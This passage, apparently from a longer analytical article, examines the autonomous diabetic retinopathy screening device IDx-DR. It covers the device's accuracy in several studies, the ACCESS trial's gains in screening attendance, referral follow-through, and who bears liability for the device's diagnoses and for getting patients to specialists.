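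The German results also complicate the trial's accuracy figures. The version used in the German study grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. When it gave a result, it rated the disease as worse than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41 per cent of patients and as milder in 4.8 per cent. It detected 94.4 per cent of severe cases. Erring towards caution is sensible in screening, but it gives specialist appointments to people who don't need them. Hunfeld and colleagues concluded that a physician should still supervise the system.

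IDx-DR's measured sensitivity also depends on the grading standard. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, it was 91 per cent by one standard and 68 per cent by another. The developer has updated the software since the original trial, but according to Innolitics, its 2021 submission to the FDA contained no new clinical data and referred back to that trial.

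### What the ACCESS trial gained

The best evidence for automated screening concerns attendance. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, of 164 people aged eight to 21. About half took the automated test during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The others received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why they should go. All 81 people in the first group completed an examination, but only 18 of the 82 analysed in the second group (22 per cent) did so within six months.

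The device's main advantage is that patients can be tested while they are already on site, which also makes a 100% completion rate less surprising. Abràmoff was one of the researchers, and the FDA had not cleared the software for patients this young, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large difference in how many patients took the test.

The second finding is weaker. The software gave 25 people an abnormal result, and 16 of them (64 per cent) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22 per cent in the other group, but people who have just heard that they may have an eye disease have a stronger reason to go than people due a routine check. Nine people with an abnormal result did not go, though some of them may not have been harmed by this. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100 per cent and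 its specificity at 78.9 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 abnormal results were false alarms.

Studies of other patients also suggest that people are more likely to attend a referral when they get their result immediately. In a Rwandan trial described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5 per cent of patients who got their result at once attended their referral, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited for a human grader. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* describes an American programme that used IDx-DR to assist human graders, in which 35.5 per cent of patients attended within three months, compared with 12 per cent of a control group.

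Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports encouraging results for African American adults, who have often been less likely to have yearly examinations. But Alvin Liu, the ophthalmologist who led the study, warned that a referral does not guarantee a patient will attend.

In the group of 1,000 patients, non-attendance would do more harm than the software's errors. At the ACCESS rate of 64 per cent, 105 of the 164 correctly detected patients would see a specialist and 59 would not, more than twice the 24 whom the device missed. At the American programme's rate of 35.5 per cent, 106 would not. If the clinic had instead referred all 1,000 without using the device and 22 per cent had gone, about 44 of the 200 with the disease would have been seen. The rates come from different groups of patients, so this is only an illustration,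 but it suggests that a clinic can gain a great deal from the device even though many correctly detected patients never see a specialist.

Few patients have had automated screening so far. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an American analysis in which fewer than 5 per cent of patients with diabetes were screened this way between 2019 and 2023, although doctors had been able to bill for it under its own code since 2021.

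### Liability for the diagnosis

A doctor who makes a careless diagnosis can normally be sued for it, but no doctor makes the diagnosis when IDx-DR reads the photographs. In AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, Abràmoff accepted that a developer who claims its AI does what a specialist does has "to assume liability". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer takes on this liability by contract, and describes the arrangement as exceptional.

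The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the same position. Its policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, is that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability" when harm arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. In *Maloney v. Rath*, the car's owner remained liable for her mechanic's work, whereas the AMA wants liability to pass to whoever does the work. That rule benefits the doctors it represents, but it also seems right, because a family doctor cannot check what a neural network has found in a retina, and the developer can correct the software in every clinic.

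AMA policy is not law, however. An AMA speaker quoted by Medical Economics said the prevailing view was still that a physician who uses AI is "ultimately responsible" for its outcomes. In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies under which AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. These policies deal with decision support and insurance claims, and are hard to apply to a device that diagnoses by itself. If family doctors had to oversee results they could not check, they could become what Ryan and colleagues call liability sinks.

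It is also unclear what the developer's promise would mean for the 24 missed patients. The FDA authorised the device knowing that it misses about one diseased patient in eight, so a court might find that nobody was negligent. The answer could depend on the contract's wording.

Neither the developer's promise nor the AMA's policy on developers covers the clinic's duties. A clinic might test a man who has complained of floaters, ignore a missing result, or let a woman with a negative result believe she doesn't need a glaucoma check. In each case the software has worked correctly, and the doctor still has role-responsibility for the patient.

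Responsibility for getting a referred patient to a specialist is less clear. In its warnings, the FDA asks physicians to review the results and advise patients about referrals, but it doesn't ask anyone to check that the patient went. The developer's work ends with the result, and the specialist may never have heard of the patient. The clinic is best placed to take on this duty because the patient is there and staff have the result within minutes. It could book the appointment before the patient leaves and assign a staff member to call anyone who misses it.
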